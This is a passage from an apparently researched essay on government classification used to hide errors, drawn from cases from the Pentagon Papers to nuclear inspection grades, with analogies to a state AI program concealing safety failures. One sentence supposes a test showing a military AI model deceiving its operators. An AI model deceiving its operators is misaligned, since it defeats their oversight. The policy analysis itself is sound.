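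The government got more time because it went on to prosecute Ellsberg and needed evidence of damage for the trial. Five months after the Supreme Court ruled, Robert Mardian, the Justice Department official in charge of internal security, called the Pentagon's latest damage assessment "totally inadequate". This seems to me the most telling document in the affair, because the department had a strong motive to find harm and had spent months with the chance to look for it.

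 Sincere fear, which Rudenstine may well be right about, is compatible with there having been little to be afraid of.

### Griswold changes his mind, twice

In February 1989 Griswold wrote in *The Washington Post* that he knew of no sign that printing the study had endangered the country. He added that there was massive overclassification, and that those who classify were mainly concerned with "governmental embarrassment of one sort or another". The article attracted a lot of attention because Griswold had argued for secrecy.

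Two years later he learned at a seminar that Ellsberg had held back the diplomatic volumes. He then called the Supreme Court's ruling "a sort of phantom decision", because the newspapers had never had the material that worried him most. He still thought the parts they obtained had caused no measurable harm. Two of the government's witnesses came to similar conclusions. Vice Admiral Francis Blouin saw no great loss, and William Macomber of the State Department said the Court had probably decided properly.

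There is less evidence for Griswold's remark about embarrassment. He had long experience with classified papers, but his own list of the worst items gives the remark little support. One item, a list of ways Moscow might help Hanoi, would embarrass nobody. Officials seem to have defended the marking on most of the eleven items out of caution or habit. The embarrassing material was elsewhere in the study, and since every page had the same marking, nobody can check whether officials were quicker to classify the embarrassing pages than the dull ones.

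### Florence's half of one percent

Time's *The U.S. Mania for Classification* covered House subcommittee hearings on government secrecy that opened while the case was still fresh. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice and ambassador to the United Nations, estimated that 75% of the classified documents he had handled should never have been secret. He thought another 15% had soon stopped needing secrecy, leaving about 10% that required protection for any length of time. William Florence, the retired Air Force official, estimated that only half of 1% deserved protection.

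Florence based his figure on his long experience with classification policy, not on a count of documents. The Pentagon Papers offer a rough check. His half of 1% would be 35 of the study's 7,000 pages, but the four diplomatic volumes alone make up about 9% of its 47 volumes. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, thought more than 95% of the study could be declassified. Florence's figure was therefore probably too low for this study and Goldberg's 10% was about right, though one study of one war can't confirm either figure for the whole government. The next year, Nixon issued a new classification order, the first to forbid classifying information to hide mistakes.

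### From a history to a technical report

The Pentagon Papers were a history of past decisions, which makes them a poor guide to the risks of publishing a report on an AI model's faults. Griswold wrote in 1989 that publishing facts about past dealings rarely endangers current security. But a report on a failed safeguard may describe a weakness in a model that is still in use, and the prompts in it could still work when the report is published.

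The government has also had more success in court when protecting technical secrets. In March 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, partly because he regarded the Pentagon Papers as merely historical. The government dropped the case that September, as others were publishing similar information. Sims thinks the judge got the law wrong, because any harm was years away and a country would still have needed a large industry to build the bomb. Many attacks on an AI model's safeguards don't require such an industry, so a judge could more easily find that publishing them would cause immediate harm.

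The Gulf of Tonkin affair is a closer match because it involved a technical error inside a secret agency. On August 4, 1964, two American destroyers reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking them, two days after a real attack on one of the ships. Johnson ordered air strikes, and Congress authorized him to use force in Southeast Asia.

The incident came up in the 1971 litigation. The government told an appeals judge that printing the text of one radio message from the gulf could endanger national security, but the *Post* showed that a Senate committee had already published it. Government lawyers then objected only to the message's time markings, which they said might reveal how quickly the Americans decoded enemy traffic. This concern was more sensible, but the *Post* had not printed any time markings.

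The larger secret was that the NSA had misread the intercepts. NSA historian Robert Hanyok concluded in the agency's classified journal in 2001 that the second attack never happened. He thought the first misreading was an honest mistake, but he found that agency staff then passed on the intercepts that seemed to support an attack and left out about nine-tenths of the relevant material.

Hanyok's study stayed secret until late 2005. In October of that year, *The New York Times* cited an unnamed intelligence official who said senior people at the agency feared comparisons with the faulty intelligence before the Iraq war. An agency spokesman said the delay was meant to give the public more context. The agency released the study about a month later. An anonymous account is weak evidence of motive, and four years is not unusually slow for declassification, so the delay may have been concealment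 or ordinary caution.

The NSA's selective reporting in 1964 is better documented, and it misled officials who had all the necessary clearances. Johnson's advisers could read the agency's reports but couldn't tell which intercepts had been left out. The head of a state AI program who read only summaries of the monitoring logs would have the same difficulty knowing what was missing.

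## Does the ban on classifying to hide mistakes work?

Richard Nixon signed the first version of the ban in March 1972, less than nine months after he lost the Pentagon Papers case. His *Executive Order 11652* barred officials from classifying information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to spare a person or department embarrassment. It did not mention hiding lawbreaking. That June, Nixon approved a plan for the CIA to cite national security in warning the FBI off its investigation of the Watergate break-in.

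Jimmy Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978) added violations of law to the list and worded the rule more broadly, so that classification "may not be used to conceal" anything on the list. Ronald Reagan's *Executive Order 12356* (1982) kept violations of law on the list but went back to Nixon's phrase "in order to". Bill Clinton's order of 1995 and George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13292* (2003) repeated Reagan's wording almost exactly.

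The Obama administration made the last change to the ban in 2009. Section 1.7 now forbids officials to classify information, keep it classified, or fail to declassify it in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to spare a person or institution embarrassment. Under Bush's text, an official who classified a file for a good reason and kept it secret years later to avoid a scandal had arguably broken no rule.

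Obama's order is still in force. In August 2026 the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) issued new appeal procedures under it, and described the order in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) as the source of the classification rules. But the ban will last only as long as presidents keep it.

Section 1.7(b), which goes back to Carter, applies regardless of motive. It protects basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security, so an official who classified a general result about how neural networks learn could break the rule even with good intentions. But the order does not define basic research, and the term probably would not cover a test showing that a particular military model deceives its operators, which someone would be more likely to hide.

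### A rule about purpose

The ban is weak because it forbids classifying for a particular purpose. Officials already can't classify an embarrassing document unless its release could damage national security, so the ban adds nothing for documents that fail this condition. For documents that meet it, the ban matters only if somebody can prove that the official was trying to avoid embarrassment. The order does not cover cases where an official wanted both to avoid embarrassment and to prevent damage.

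Major General Antonio Taguba's 2004 report on the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq found that detainees had suffered "sadistic, blatant, and wanton criminal abuses" between October and December 2003. Someone marked the report Secret, including the paragraph with those words. When a reporter asked why, General Peter Pace said he did not know, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the reporter to ask the classifier, according to Secrecy News' *Torture Report May Have Broken Classification Rules* (2004).

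There was a case for keeping some of the report secret, because it described escapes and guard shortages at a prison that insurgents were shelling, and an attacker could have used those details. The paragraph on the abuse contained no such details. But an official could still have argued that publishing it would enrage people across the Arab world, endanger American soldiers and harm relations with friendly governments. That argument fits the order, which defines damage to national security to include harm to foreign relations. Perversely, worse misconduct makes the damage easier to describe.

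Secrecy News pointed out that the Pentagon could deny having classified the report "in order to" hide crimes, even though hiding them was the direct result. Carter's wording might have made that defence a little harder. The Pentagon never had to make it, because someone leaked the report and it soon spread online.

A report on a failed AI safeguard could easily contain the same mixture. If it showed that managers had ignored a warning, one of them could classify the whole report and cite the prompts that defeated the safeguard as the reason.

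### Challenges from inside

Anyone who lawfully holds information may challenge its marking under section 1.8 if they believe in good faith that the marking is wrong. The agency must offer an impartial reviewer, protect the challenger from retribution and explain the right to appeal to the interagency panel, ISCAP. Nixon's order only required the original classifier to look at the document again.

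People inside the system do use this right, but seldom. *Document Friday the FY 2010 ISOO Report to the President* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted, reported 722 formal challenges in fiscal 2010, of which 16% succeeded. It attributed the low number to most people with clearances not knowing they have the right. For fiscal 2016, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported 954 challenges and a success rate of about 17%, down from over 40%. Agencies counted 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, or roughly 51,000 for every challenge filed in fiscal 2016.

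These totals don't show how many challengers alleged concealment. Some may have argued that information needed more protection, which section 1.8 also allows. Later figures are harder to find. ISOO left the number of challenges out of its fiscal 2018 report, as Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) noted.

An engineer who suspected a manager of classifying a document to hide a fault would probably do best not to mention the manager's motive. If the engineer could show that releasing the document would do no damage, it would have to be declassified whatever the manager had intended. If release might do damage, accusing the manager of concealment would antagonize them and probably leave the document secret.

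### The Leonard complaint

People inside or outside the government can also complain to ISOO, which can require an agency to declassify information, subject to appeal to the president. The Federation of American Scientists (2004) complained about the Taguba report, citing section 1.7. In October 2004 ISOO (2004) replied that the Pentagon had declassified most of the classified material, including the passages in the complaint. The complaint may have helped get the text officially released, but nearly six months after the public had read it.

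J. William Leonard, who ran ISOO at the time, did not assume bad faith in such cases. That summer he asked the Pentagon why it had once classified parts of a memo on interrogating detainees, including a discussion of how the methods might affect criminal prosecutions. He told The Washington Times (2004) that officials classified information "almost reflexively". He was angrier about a secret Justice Department memo on interrogation. In the Federation of American Scientists' *The OLC Torture Memo as a Failure of the Classification System*, he compared learning of it to discovering a secret article of the Constitution.

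After leaving office, Leonard tested the complaint procedure. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, had complained internally about waste in a surveillance program. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act, and the first count concerned an email titled "What a Success". The Justice Department told Drake's lawyers that the email was Secret because it revealed technical details of the agency's capabilities and "a specific level of effort and commitment".

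Leonard, an expert for the defence, had read the email. He wrote to ISOO that it contained no technical details, only a message to encourage the staff and some unclassified program nicknames (Leonard, 2011). In March 2011 the government told Drake's lawyers that the email no longer needed protection, because the NSA had updated the relevant classification guide in July 2010. Leonard could not see how a new guide would make real details of an attack on a government computer harmless. He wrote that in 34 years of federal service he had never seen "a more willful example" of improper classification. He asked ISOO to determine whether NSA and Justice Department officials had broken the rules, and said that those responsible should be punished.

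ISOO took 17 months to answer. In December 2012 its director, John Fitzpatrick, found no violation in either the original classification or its continuation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed*. Leonard replied that the original marking looked like a reflex to him too, but he objected that senior officials later relied on it to prosecute Drake and defended it with false statements. Fitzpatrick said decisions about prosecutions were outside his authority.

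Leonard's complaint was about wilful misclassification and did not cite the section 1.7 ban, but the case is still discouraging for anyone who would rely on the ban. Leonard had run the oversight office, and he had the document and the government's written reasons for classifying it. Someone relying on the ban would need more evidence than that, because they would also have to prove that an official meant to hide an error.

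### Sanctions that nobody receives

Under section 5.5 of the order, officials who knowingly, wilfully or negligently classify information in violation of the order can face the same sanctions as those who leak it, from a reprimand to dismissal. Leakers can also go to prison, because criminal laws cover some disclosures, but the order provides only administrative penalties for needless classification.

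Leonard wrote to Fitzpatrick that no government official had ever been held accountable for abusing the classification system. When the Federation of American Scientists asked Fitzpatrick why, he named no counterexample and blamed a culture that rewards protecting information and does less to police overclassification. No punishment for breaking the section 1.7 ban has become public since then.

The procedure makes punishment unlikely even if ISOO agrees with a complaint. ISOO's director reports a violation to the head of the agency concerned, who decides what to do. If the concealment protected the agency, its head has little reason to punish anyone for it. Leonard later testified that as director he had struggled even to stop agencies from weakening the rules when he lacked strong White House support.

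Inspectors general could look for documents classified to hide mistakes, but their reviews have focused on procedure. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* criticized the Pentagon's inspector general for mostly examining how officials classified documents and paying less attention to what they classified and why. Such a review can find a missing signature, but it would not reveal that a correctly marked document was classified to hide a scandal.

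### Arguing concealment in court

Lawsuits have the advantage that judges don't work for the agency, but in practice Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act has proved nearly impenetrable, as Perlin (2020) puts it. The exemption lets agencies withhold records only if they are "in fact properly classified" under the executive order, which rules out records classified to hide a crime. Since 1974 judges have had the power to read the records in private and decide for themselves whether they were properly classified.

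Courts give "substantial weight" to an agency's sworn statement, and will usually accept one that is plausible, reasonably specific and uncontradicted, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, a guide for people seeking records. A requester can overcome that deference with evidence of bad faith, but the best evidence is often in the records the agency is withholding.

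In a leading concealment case, a requester argued that the CIA had classified records about Guantanamo Bay detainees to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. The CIA said that terrorists could use the material as propaganda, and gave four other reasons for secrecy. Because the requester challenged only the propaganda claim, the federal appeals court in Washington did not decide whether the CIA had been hiding anything. The court found, in a passage quoted by the Department of Justice, that "even ignoring the propaganda justification", disclosing how the agency captured, held and questioned people could plausibly damage its work.

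The ruling shows how courts usually avoid the question of motive. If one of the agency's reasons is plausible, the judge doesn't have to consider whether it had a forbidden purpose. The Reporters Committee therefore sensibly advises people who allege such a purpose to argue that none of the claimed harms could reasonably be expected. But a requester who can prove that would win even without the ban.

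Courts have even accepted public anger as damage to national security. One court upheld the CIA's refusal to release 52 photographs and video recordings of Osama bin Laden's death and burial, partly because they might inflame al-Qaeda's sympathizers. Another court let the Army withhold a compilation of unclassified ratings of its main combat units' resources, because the ratings together revealed how well the Army could fight.

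Requesters sometimes win on other grounds. In June 2019 a federal judge in Washington rejected the FBI's use of Exemption 1 in a case CNN brought, because the bureau had not explained how disclosure would cause harm. Such rulings may be reversed on appeal. In the late 1970s a district court ordered the FBI to disclose parts of two classified documents, but an appeals court reversed that part of the ruling in 1981, according to the Department of Justice.

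No court is known to have ordered an agency to release a record because officials classified it to hide wrongdoing or error. An allegation of misconduct can still help a requester by persuading a judge to read the file. Such an allegation helped one requester, who wanted to know whether the CIA had obstructed the investigation of President Kennedy's assassination, win a private review by a judge.

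### The B-29 crash

The Supreme Court made its most important decision about secrecy and official mistakes almost twenty years before the ban existed. The case arose from an accident on October 6, 1948, when a B-29 bomber testing secret electronic equipment caught fire and crashed near Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen men on board. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government for negligence and asked for the Air Force's accident report.

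The Air Force refused to hand over the report. Its secretary told the court that the plane had been on a highly secret mission, and its chief lawyer swore that disclosure would seriously hamper national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The government offered to let the widows' lawyers question the three surviving crew members instead. The trial judge asked to read the report privately, and when the government refused, he ruled for the widows and awarded them $225,000.

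In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court reversed that judgment by six votes to three. It recognized a state secrets privilege, which lets the government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. A judge must decide whether the claim is justified, but should not insist on seeing the evidence if the circumstances already show the danger. The majority also thought the widows needed the report less because they could question the survivors. None of the justices had read the report. The widows settled for $170,000.

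In 2000 Judith Loether, whose father had died in the crash, found the declassified report through a website that sold accident records. It gave no technical description of the secret equipment but contained strong evidence of negligence. The investigators did not consider the plane safe to fly. The Air Force had not fitted heat shields that its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of engine fires, and nobody had briefed the civilians on how to escape.

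The families asked the courts to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the judges. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia refused in *Herring v. United States* (2005). To undo such an old judgment, the families had to show that an officer of the court had committed intentional fraud. The judges found that the Air Force's statements could reasonably be read as true, because the officials had not clearly sworn that the report described the equipment and may have meant that details of the bomber and its mission were sensitive. In 2006, the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

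That reading is defensible. The report named the electronics squadron running the project and revealed that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. American crews were flying B-29s over Korea while the case was in the courts. The Soviet Union had already copied the bomber, so its basic design was no longer much of a secret, but a report on its engine fires might have been useful to crews flying the copy. Officials may also have wanted to protect accident investigations in general, since witnesses speak more freely if their statements won't be used in court.

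But none of this explains why a judge could not read the report in private and remove the few sensitive lines. The finding about the heat shields was central to the widows' case and had little to do with the secret equipment. By refusing, the Air Force protected both the mission and itself, and the surviving evidence doesn't show which mattered more to the officials.

In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder extended the principle of section 1.7 to the state secrets privilege, promising that the Justice Department would not defend its use to hide lawbreaking, error or embarrassment. He invoked the privilege himself in 2013 in *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, a suit by a Malaysian scholar whom the government had put on its no-fly list. The trial revealed that an FBI agent had ticked the wrong boxes on a form in 2004. The agent testified that he learned of his mistake only during the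 lawsuit, so secrecy may have hidden the error even from Holder when he invoked the privilege.

### Nuclear, British and Chinese rules

The Department of Energy's regulations contain a similar ban for nuclear Restricted Data. That ban is harder to enforce because such data are secret from the start, so an official accused of concealment can reply that nobody decided to classify them.

British judges stated a version of the principle thirty years before Nixon. In *Duncan v Cammell Laird* (1942), relatives of men who had died in the submarine *Thetis* asked for its plans. The House of Lords let the Admiralty refuse, but added that ministers could not withhold documents merely to avoid criticism in public or in Parliament. In *Conway v Rimmer* (1968), the Lords confirmed that judges could read disputed documents themselves, which gave them a practical way to check. But Britain's Freedom of Information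 Act completely exempts information from or about the intelligence services, and an official who reveals wrongdoing has no public-interest defence under the Official Secrets Act 1989.

China's rules also forbid agencies from classifying matters that the law requires them to publish, and officials can face discipline for classifying what they should not. But the government's own secrecy departments settle disputes about what counts as a state secret, and the category has been very broad. Until 2005 it included the death tolls of natural disasters.

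## When have American weapons programs hidden safety failures?

A state AI program's test results and incident reports would be more like reports in which technical staff found something wrong with their own work than like the Pentagon Papers. Staff in American weapons programs have written such reports since the 1940s. Outsiders can now read some of them and work out who withheld them and for how long. The reason is usually harder to establish, except in the oldest case, where officials wrote it down.

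### The plutonium injections

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, injected patients with plutonium to learn how the body distributes and excretes it. In late 1946, Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients because he thought it revealed nothing that the classification guide protected. A few weeks later, on January 1, 1947, a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), took over the project and its files.

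An Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) declassification officer blocked the report's release on February 28. The officer wrote that the report would have "a very poor effect on the public" and that the government was open to "a devastating lawsuit" unless the doctors had documents to cover them legally. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Clinton created in 1994, quotes the note in *The AEC's Reaction*. The committee concluded in 1995 that the AEC had kept the report secret to avoid a lawsuit and publicity, not to defend the country against foreign powers.

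In March the head of the AEC's medical division, Major Brundage, sided with the public relations staff "primarily because of medical legal aspects". He added that outsiders had no plutonium to experiment with and so did not need the paper. On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood made the decision a policy, telling the AEC's Oak Ridge office in a memo transcribed by the blogger Valtin (2012) to release nothing about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

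In July the declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory reported that the heads of its biology and health divisions thought releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. The AEC still refused to release them, on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium as a treatment.

Meanwhile, the AEC's general manager, Carroll Wilson, was writing rules for future experiments. An experiment had to offer some prospect of helping the patient, and two doctors had to certify that the patient understood and was willing. None of the seventeen injections doctors had already given met these conditions. The AEC also used the rules to decide what to declassify. It could release reports of experiments that had complied, but had to keep the others secret. A state AI program could likewise release only the evaluations in which a model met the program's own safety standard.

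The policy soon covered more than deliberate experiments. According to a May 1947 note that ACHRE found, declassification staff were treating routine health checks on plant workers and accidental exposures to plutonium as human experiments. A colonel had said that only deliberate experiments needed to be secret. Until at least April 1949, public relations and insurance officials reviewed medical research before the AEC declassified it. The insurance staff worried that one report "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, though they could not say that publishing it would harm the AEC unfairly.

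In 1950 several of the doctors began a fuller report on the plutonium injections. Its data became the basis for safety procedures for plutonium workers, but the Atomic Energy Commission marked the report Confidential, and the public could not get it until 1971. The memos explaining the secrecy did not become public until the 1990s.

Haywood's memo is unusually strong evidence of motive, partly because of its date. ACHRE found that the classification guidelines of the time told officials to protect the government's "prestige" as well as national security. Truman limited classification to national security matters in 1951, and Nixon's explicit ban followed in 1972. Haywood was not breaking any such order, so he had no reason to be evasive with a colleague. An official who wrote the same memo today would be recording a violation of the section 1.7 ban. The lack of similar memos from later decades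 is therefore weak evidence that the motive disappeared.

According to ACHRE, the AEC was less candid in public, where it said that only national security justified secrecy. The committee allowed for some overlap between the motives, because a few officials may have believed that hostile public opinion itself endangered national security.

### Thirty incidents at Savannah River

From the early 1950s the chemical company Du Pont ran five government reactors near Aiken, South Carolina, that made plutonium and tritium for nuclear weapons. In August 1988 its operators had trouble restarting one of them. Inspectors from the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons plants, concluded that the operators had neither understood the problem nor followed procedures. Congress scheduled a hearing for September 30.

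Robert Alvarez, a Senate investigator, recalls in the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability's *Savannah River* that the day before the hearing, someone slipped him a summary of thirty serious safety lapses and near misses at the plant. G. C. Ridgely, a Du Pont supervisor, had compiled the list in 1985. In 1960, operators restarting a reactor had let its power rise at more than twelve times the safe rate. In 1970, two fuel rods had melted and contaminated the inside of a reactor. Physics Today's *Perils of Aging US Weapons Plants Stir Outrage*, published that November, reports that Ridgely blamed many of the incidents on "gross procedural violations".

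Congress also released a memo by Frederick Christensen, a Du Pont engineer who had retired in 1981. It described a day in 1965 when a foreman tried to stop a leak by shutting off the water to a reactor, which might have caused an explosion. A senior supervisor stopped him, and Christensen wrote that "one trained man stood between us and disaster."

Du Pont and the government disagreed about who had kept the accidents quiet. Department of Energy officials admitted that the department and its predecessors had withheld reports of serious accidents from the public. Du Pont replied that it had dutifully notified the regional federal offices, and its chairman called the criticism "a bum rap". Both statements could be true if the regional offices had not passed the reports on. Glenn Seaborg, a former chairman of the AEC, could not remember hearing about many of the incidents. The General Accounting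 Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, asked at the hearing whether the department or its contractors were really in control.

Robert Seamans, who had run the agency that came between the AEC and the Department of Energy, guessed at why local managers had not passed the news to their superiors. They might have wanted to avoid worrying administrators, drawing blame to the operators, frightening the neighbours or giving the impression that the plants could not make enough plutonium and tritium. Withholding news to avoid blame is plainly concealment. Withholding it to avoid raising doubts about production is harder to classify, because secrecy about a shaky tritium supply would have kept useful information from the Soviet Union as well as Congress.

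Forrest Remick, vice chairman of the committee that advised on reactor safety, denied that there had been a cover-up. In *No "Runaway," No Cover-Up at Savannah River*, Remick (1988) wrote that plant staff had drawn up the list because his committee recommended that they learn from past incidents. The staff presented it to the committee in 1986 and later to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The plant had run a formal system for reporting incidents since 1967 and sent the department daily and monthly reports. Remick also thought the press had exaggerated the August incident, in which the reactor's power drifted up by 2% before an operator corrected it.

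Remick had a reputation to defend, since his committee had known about the list for two years. But his claims are specific, and they make it hard to believe that Du Pont was hiding the list from everyone outside the company. The National Research Council had also published a report in October 1987 that criticized safety at the weapons reactors and mentioned about 200 unresolved incidents. Remick conceded that some officials in Washington had been unaware of the list and attributed this partly to their being new, but his account does not explain why the department's headquarters knew so little.

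The incidents may have stayed out of sight for decades without anyone deciding to hide them. The department oversaw its own nuclear safety until Congress created a separate board that year, and nobody outside it was responsible for requesting the reports. A state AI program that hired a company to build and test its models could lose incident reports the same way, between the contractor and headquarters.

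### The bombs at Goldsboro

In early 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. The Air Force reported there had been no danger of a nuclear explosion, according to *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*. Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, finished its analysis of the bombs in February.

The plane's breakup pulled out safety pins and started the arming sequence in both bombs. The first landed nearly intact and didn't explode because its arming switch was still at "safe". The second fell without a working parachute, so the timer that activates its high-voltage battery never started. The impact turned its switch to "armed" but also broke the contacts that the bomb needed to detonate. A crash could evidently arm the same type of switch that had kept the first bomb from exploding.

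In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote a secret two-page memo about the 1961 Goldsboro accident. He concluded that a "simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a catastrophe (reprinted in Connecticut Public, 2013). The writer Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through a freedom of information request, and *The Guardian* published it in September 2013, 52 years after the crash. The National Security Archive published Sandia's original analysis in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

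The government had a good reason to keep part of this secret. American bombers commonly carried that model of switch, and explaining how it failed could have helped a saboteur. But the government could have told the public that the bombs had come close to exploding without describing the wiring. The Air Force's statement was defensible in a narrow sense, since the first bomb's switch worked as designed, and the Air Force may have made the statement before Sandia had finished its work.

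There is little direct evidence of why the Goldsboro papers were kept secret. In a 1959 study of weapon safety, Sandia's experts warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could produce a public reaction leading to "disastrous curtailment of military readiness". People in the program clearly worried about public opinion, but the warning was about an actual explosion and came two years before the Goldsboro crash. A critic can reasonably infer that the same worry kept the papers secret, but the evidence for this is weak.

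The 1959 study also shows how poorly government agencies shared information about accidents with each other. Its apparent author, a young physicist named Carl Carlson, had to extract accident data from reluctant armed services. He recommended that the Defense Department create a channel to tell the AEC about every accident and incident. Even the president could be uninformed. In 1958 Dwight Eisenhower reassured the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about weapon safety without knowing that the military was about to introduce bombs with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside, which created new risks.

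In the mid-1970s, Sandia's experts reviewed the whole stockpile and could not predict, for any weapon, how likely certain kinds of accident were to set it off. Senior officials reasoned that because no bomb had ever gone off by accident, they could commission more studies and wait for better weapons. The experts found this disturbing and prepared a list of weapons to retire or modify. Four, including two types of bomb, needed attention on a "time urgent" basis. The Pentagon accepted the recommendations in principle in 1979, but the same four weapons were still a concern in 1987, when R. N. Brodie wrote a secret history of the safety program for Sandia.

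The officials responsible for this delay had received the warnings, and secrecy spared them from having to defend the delay in public. The National Security Archive obtained Brodie's history through a declassification request to the Department of Energy and published it in 2014, roughly forty years after the warnings began.

The public learned of similar problems much earlier, in December 1990, when a panel of physicists led by Sidney Drell reported to the House Armed Services Committee. Its unclassified report criticized the safety of several warheads, including the new Trident II submarine missile's warhead, which contained ordinary explosive instead of a type that is much harder to set off by accident. The panel could say this publicly without explaining how to build the warhead.

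### A letter that became secret

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the White House on May 11, 2000, about the planned national missile defence system after analysing data from its first flight test. According to the Arms Control Association, he alleged that an attacker could easily get past the defence and that the Pentagon's missile defence office and its contractors had manipulated test data to hide this. The office reviewed the letter and decided that it contained classified information.

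GAO's *DOD Security Classification* (2001) traces the information in Postol's letter to a mistake by a government investigator. Nira Schwartz, who had worked for a contractor on the system, sued the company in 1996, and the Pentagon's criminal investigators looked into her accusations. One of them tried to black out the secret parts of a classified report himself, then gave Schwartz copies to use at home. He should have had the missile defence office check them first. Schwartz passed the copies to Postol, who attached them to his letter.

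The Federation of American Scientists had already put the letter on the web when the missile defence office classified it. CBS News quoted a spokesman for the office as saying, "Just because it is made public doesn't mean it's declassified." On June 21, three Pentagon security officers visited Postol at MIT without an appointment and tried to get him to read a classified letter about the matter. He refused because he thought reading it would prevent him from criticizing the system in public. Because Postol held a security clearance, he had more to fear from the classification than a foreign reader of the website did.

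GAO concluded that the Pentagon had followed the executive order. The missile defence office's classification was derivative, so the office only had to compare the attachments with information that was already classified. Postol told GAO that, after rereading the papers, he thought someone might have released classified information by accident.

That finding seriously weakens the claim that the office classified the letter to silence him, but it doesn't establish the motive, because the comparison would have had the same result whether officials wanted to protect the data or to stop an argument they were losing. The comparison also didn't test whether the original report should have been secret.

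The fraud allegation has held up less well. A review by the Justice and Defense departments found no basis for it in 1999, and Tony Capaccio reported for Bloomberg in May 2001 that the FBI had also cleared the contractor, TRW, of manipulating the results. If the investigators were right, the office had no fraud to hide, though it might still have wanted to avoid a public dispute about whether the system worked.

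A better example of reluctance from the same program did not involve classification. In September 2000 the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, Philip Coyle, mentioned at a hearing an August report on the system's testing. Members of Congress asked for it. The Pentagon gave it to them on May 31, 2001, and asked them not to make it public, according to the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*. Representative John Tierney pointed out that the Pentagon had never claimed anything in the report was classified. He believed the Pentagon wanted to hide evidence of "critical flaws". His case is stronger because the Pentagon made no security claim, but the motive is still his inference.

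### Grades that became secret

Most of these disputes were about a particular document, but the Pentagon has also twice made a whole class of inspection results secret, shortly after some of those results embarrassed it.

A Navy board has inspected warships under an act of Congress since 1882. In 2008 it rated the destroyer *Stout* and the cruiser *Chosin* unfit for combat, according to Military Times' *2 ships deemed unfit for combat*. Three other ships had received the same rating in fiscal 2007. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, asked why the commanders above the *Stout* and *Chosin* had not known about their condition.

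Later that year the Navy made the inspection reports secret. Officials said they did this for security and not because of the failures. The rule was still in force in December 2011, when the head of the Navy, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, defended it on the grounds that reports on ships' readiness for missions were also classified.

Van Tol, by then an analyst at a Washington research group, rejected the comparison in an article that the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments excerpted as *CNO: INSURV Reports Should Stay Classified*. He argued that readiness reports reveal what a ship currently cannot do, while inspection reports describe problems found in port, which the crew fixes before deploying. He also noted that the inspection reports had been unclassified throughout the Cold War, when the Navy faced a much stronger rival, and asked what had changed in 2008.

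The Navy's answer about consistency does not really address this question. But the Navy may have been right to worry that anyone with an internet connection could now collect the reports and look for weaknesses across the fleet. The argument that the Navy was hiding failures rests almost entirely on the timing.

In 2017 the Pentagon similarly began classifying the grades that units receive in nuclear weapons inspections. Inspectors regularly check whether bases store, guard and handle the weapons safely. The Pentagon had long released the overall grades while withholding the details. That March, the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised an instruction to classify the grades as Confidential or higher. Pons wrote in an Air Force notice, *Nuclear Inspection grade restricted in evaluation, decoration and award comments*, that the purpose was to avoid "revealing potential vulnerabilities to adversary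 forces".

The public learned of the change from a notice meant for people who write performance reports. Air Force staff could no longer mention a nuclear inspection grade in a promotion form or medal nomination. The instruction itself was unclassified, but the Pentagon refused to give the Associated Press (AP) a copy.

The AP's 2013 and 2014 reports on security lapses and poor training among nuclear missile crews started from publicly released inspection grades. The reports led Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel to order two reviews. One was published, and it found deep-rooted problems and recommended remedies. The other was secret, and it recommended restricting the inspection results, according to CBS News' *AP: U.S. nuclear inspection results now concealed*.

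A spokesman for the Joint Chiefs said the review had called for the Air Force to adopt the Navy's policy on nuclear inspections. A failing grade could reveal to an enemy which base had weak security, but the Pentagon could have withheld it until the unit passed a new inspection. The Pentagon had never claimed that reporting on the grades had compromised nuclear security. In the Federation of American Scientists' *USAF Upgrades Secrecy of Nuclear Weapons Inspections*, nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen said the added secrecy "sure looks handy" for hiding failures.

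The Pentagon also classified passing grades, which is consistent with Kristensen's suspicion, because if only the failures were secret, anyone could identify them from the gaps. Officials would have to classify every grade whether they wanted to hide embarrassing results or weak bases. For the same reason, a state AI program that wanted to withhold its models' failed safety tests would probably have to withhold the passes too.

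### Delays and motives

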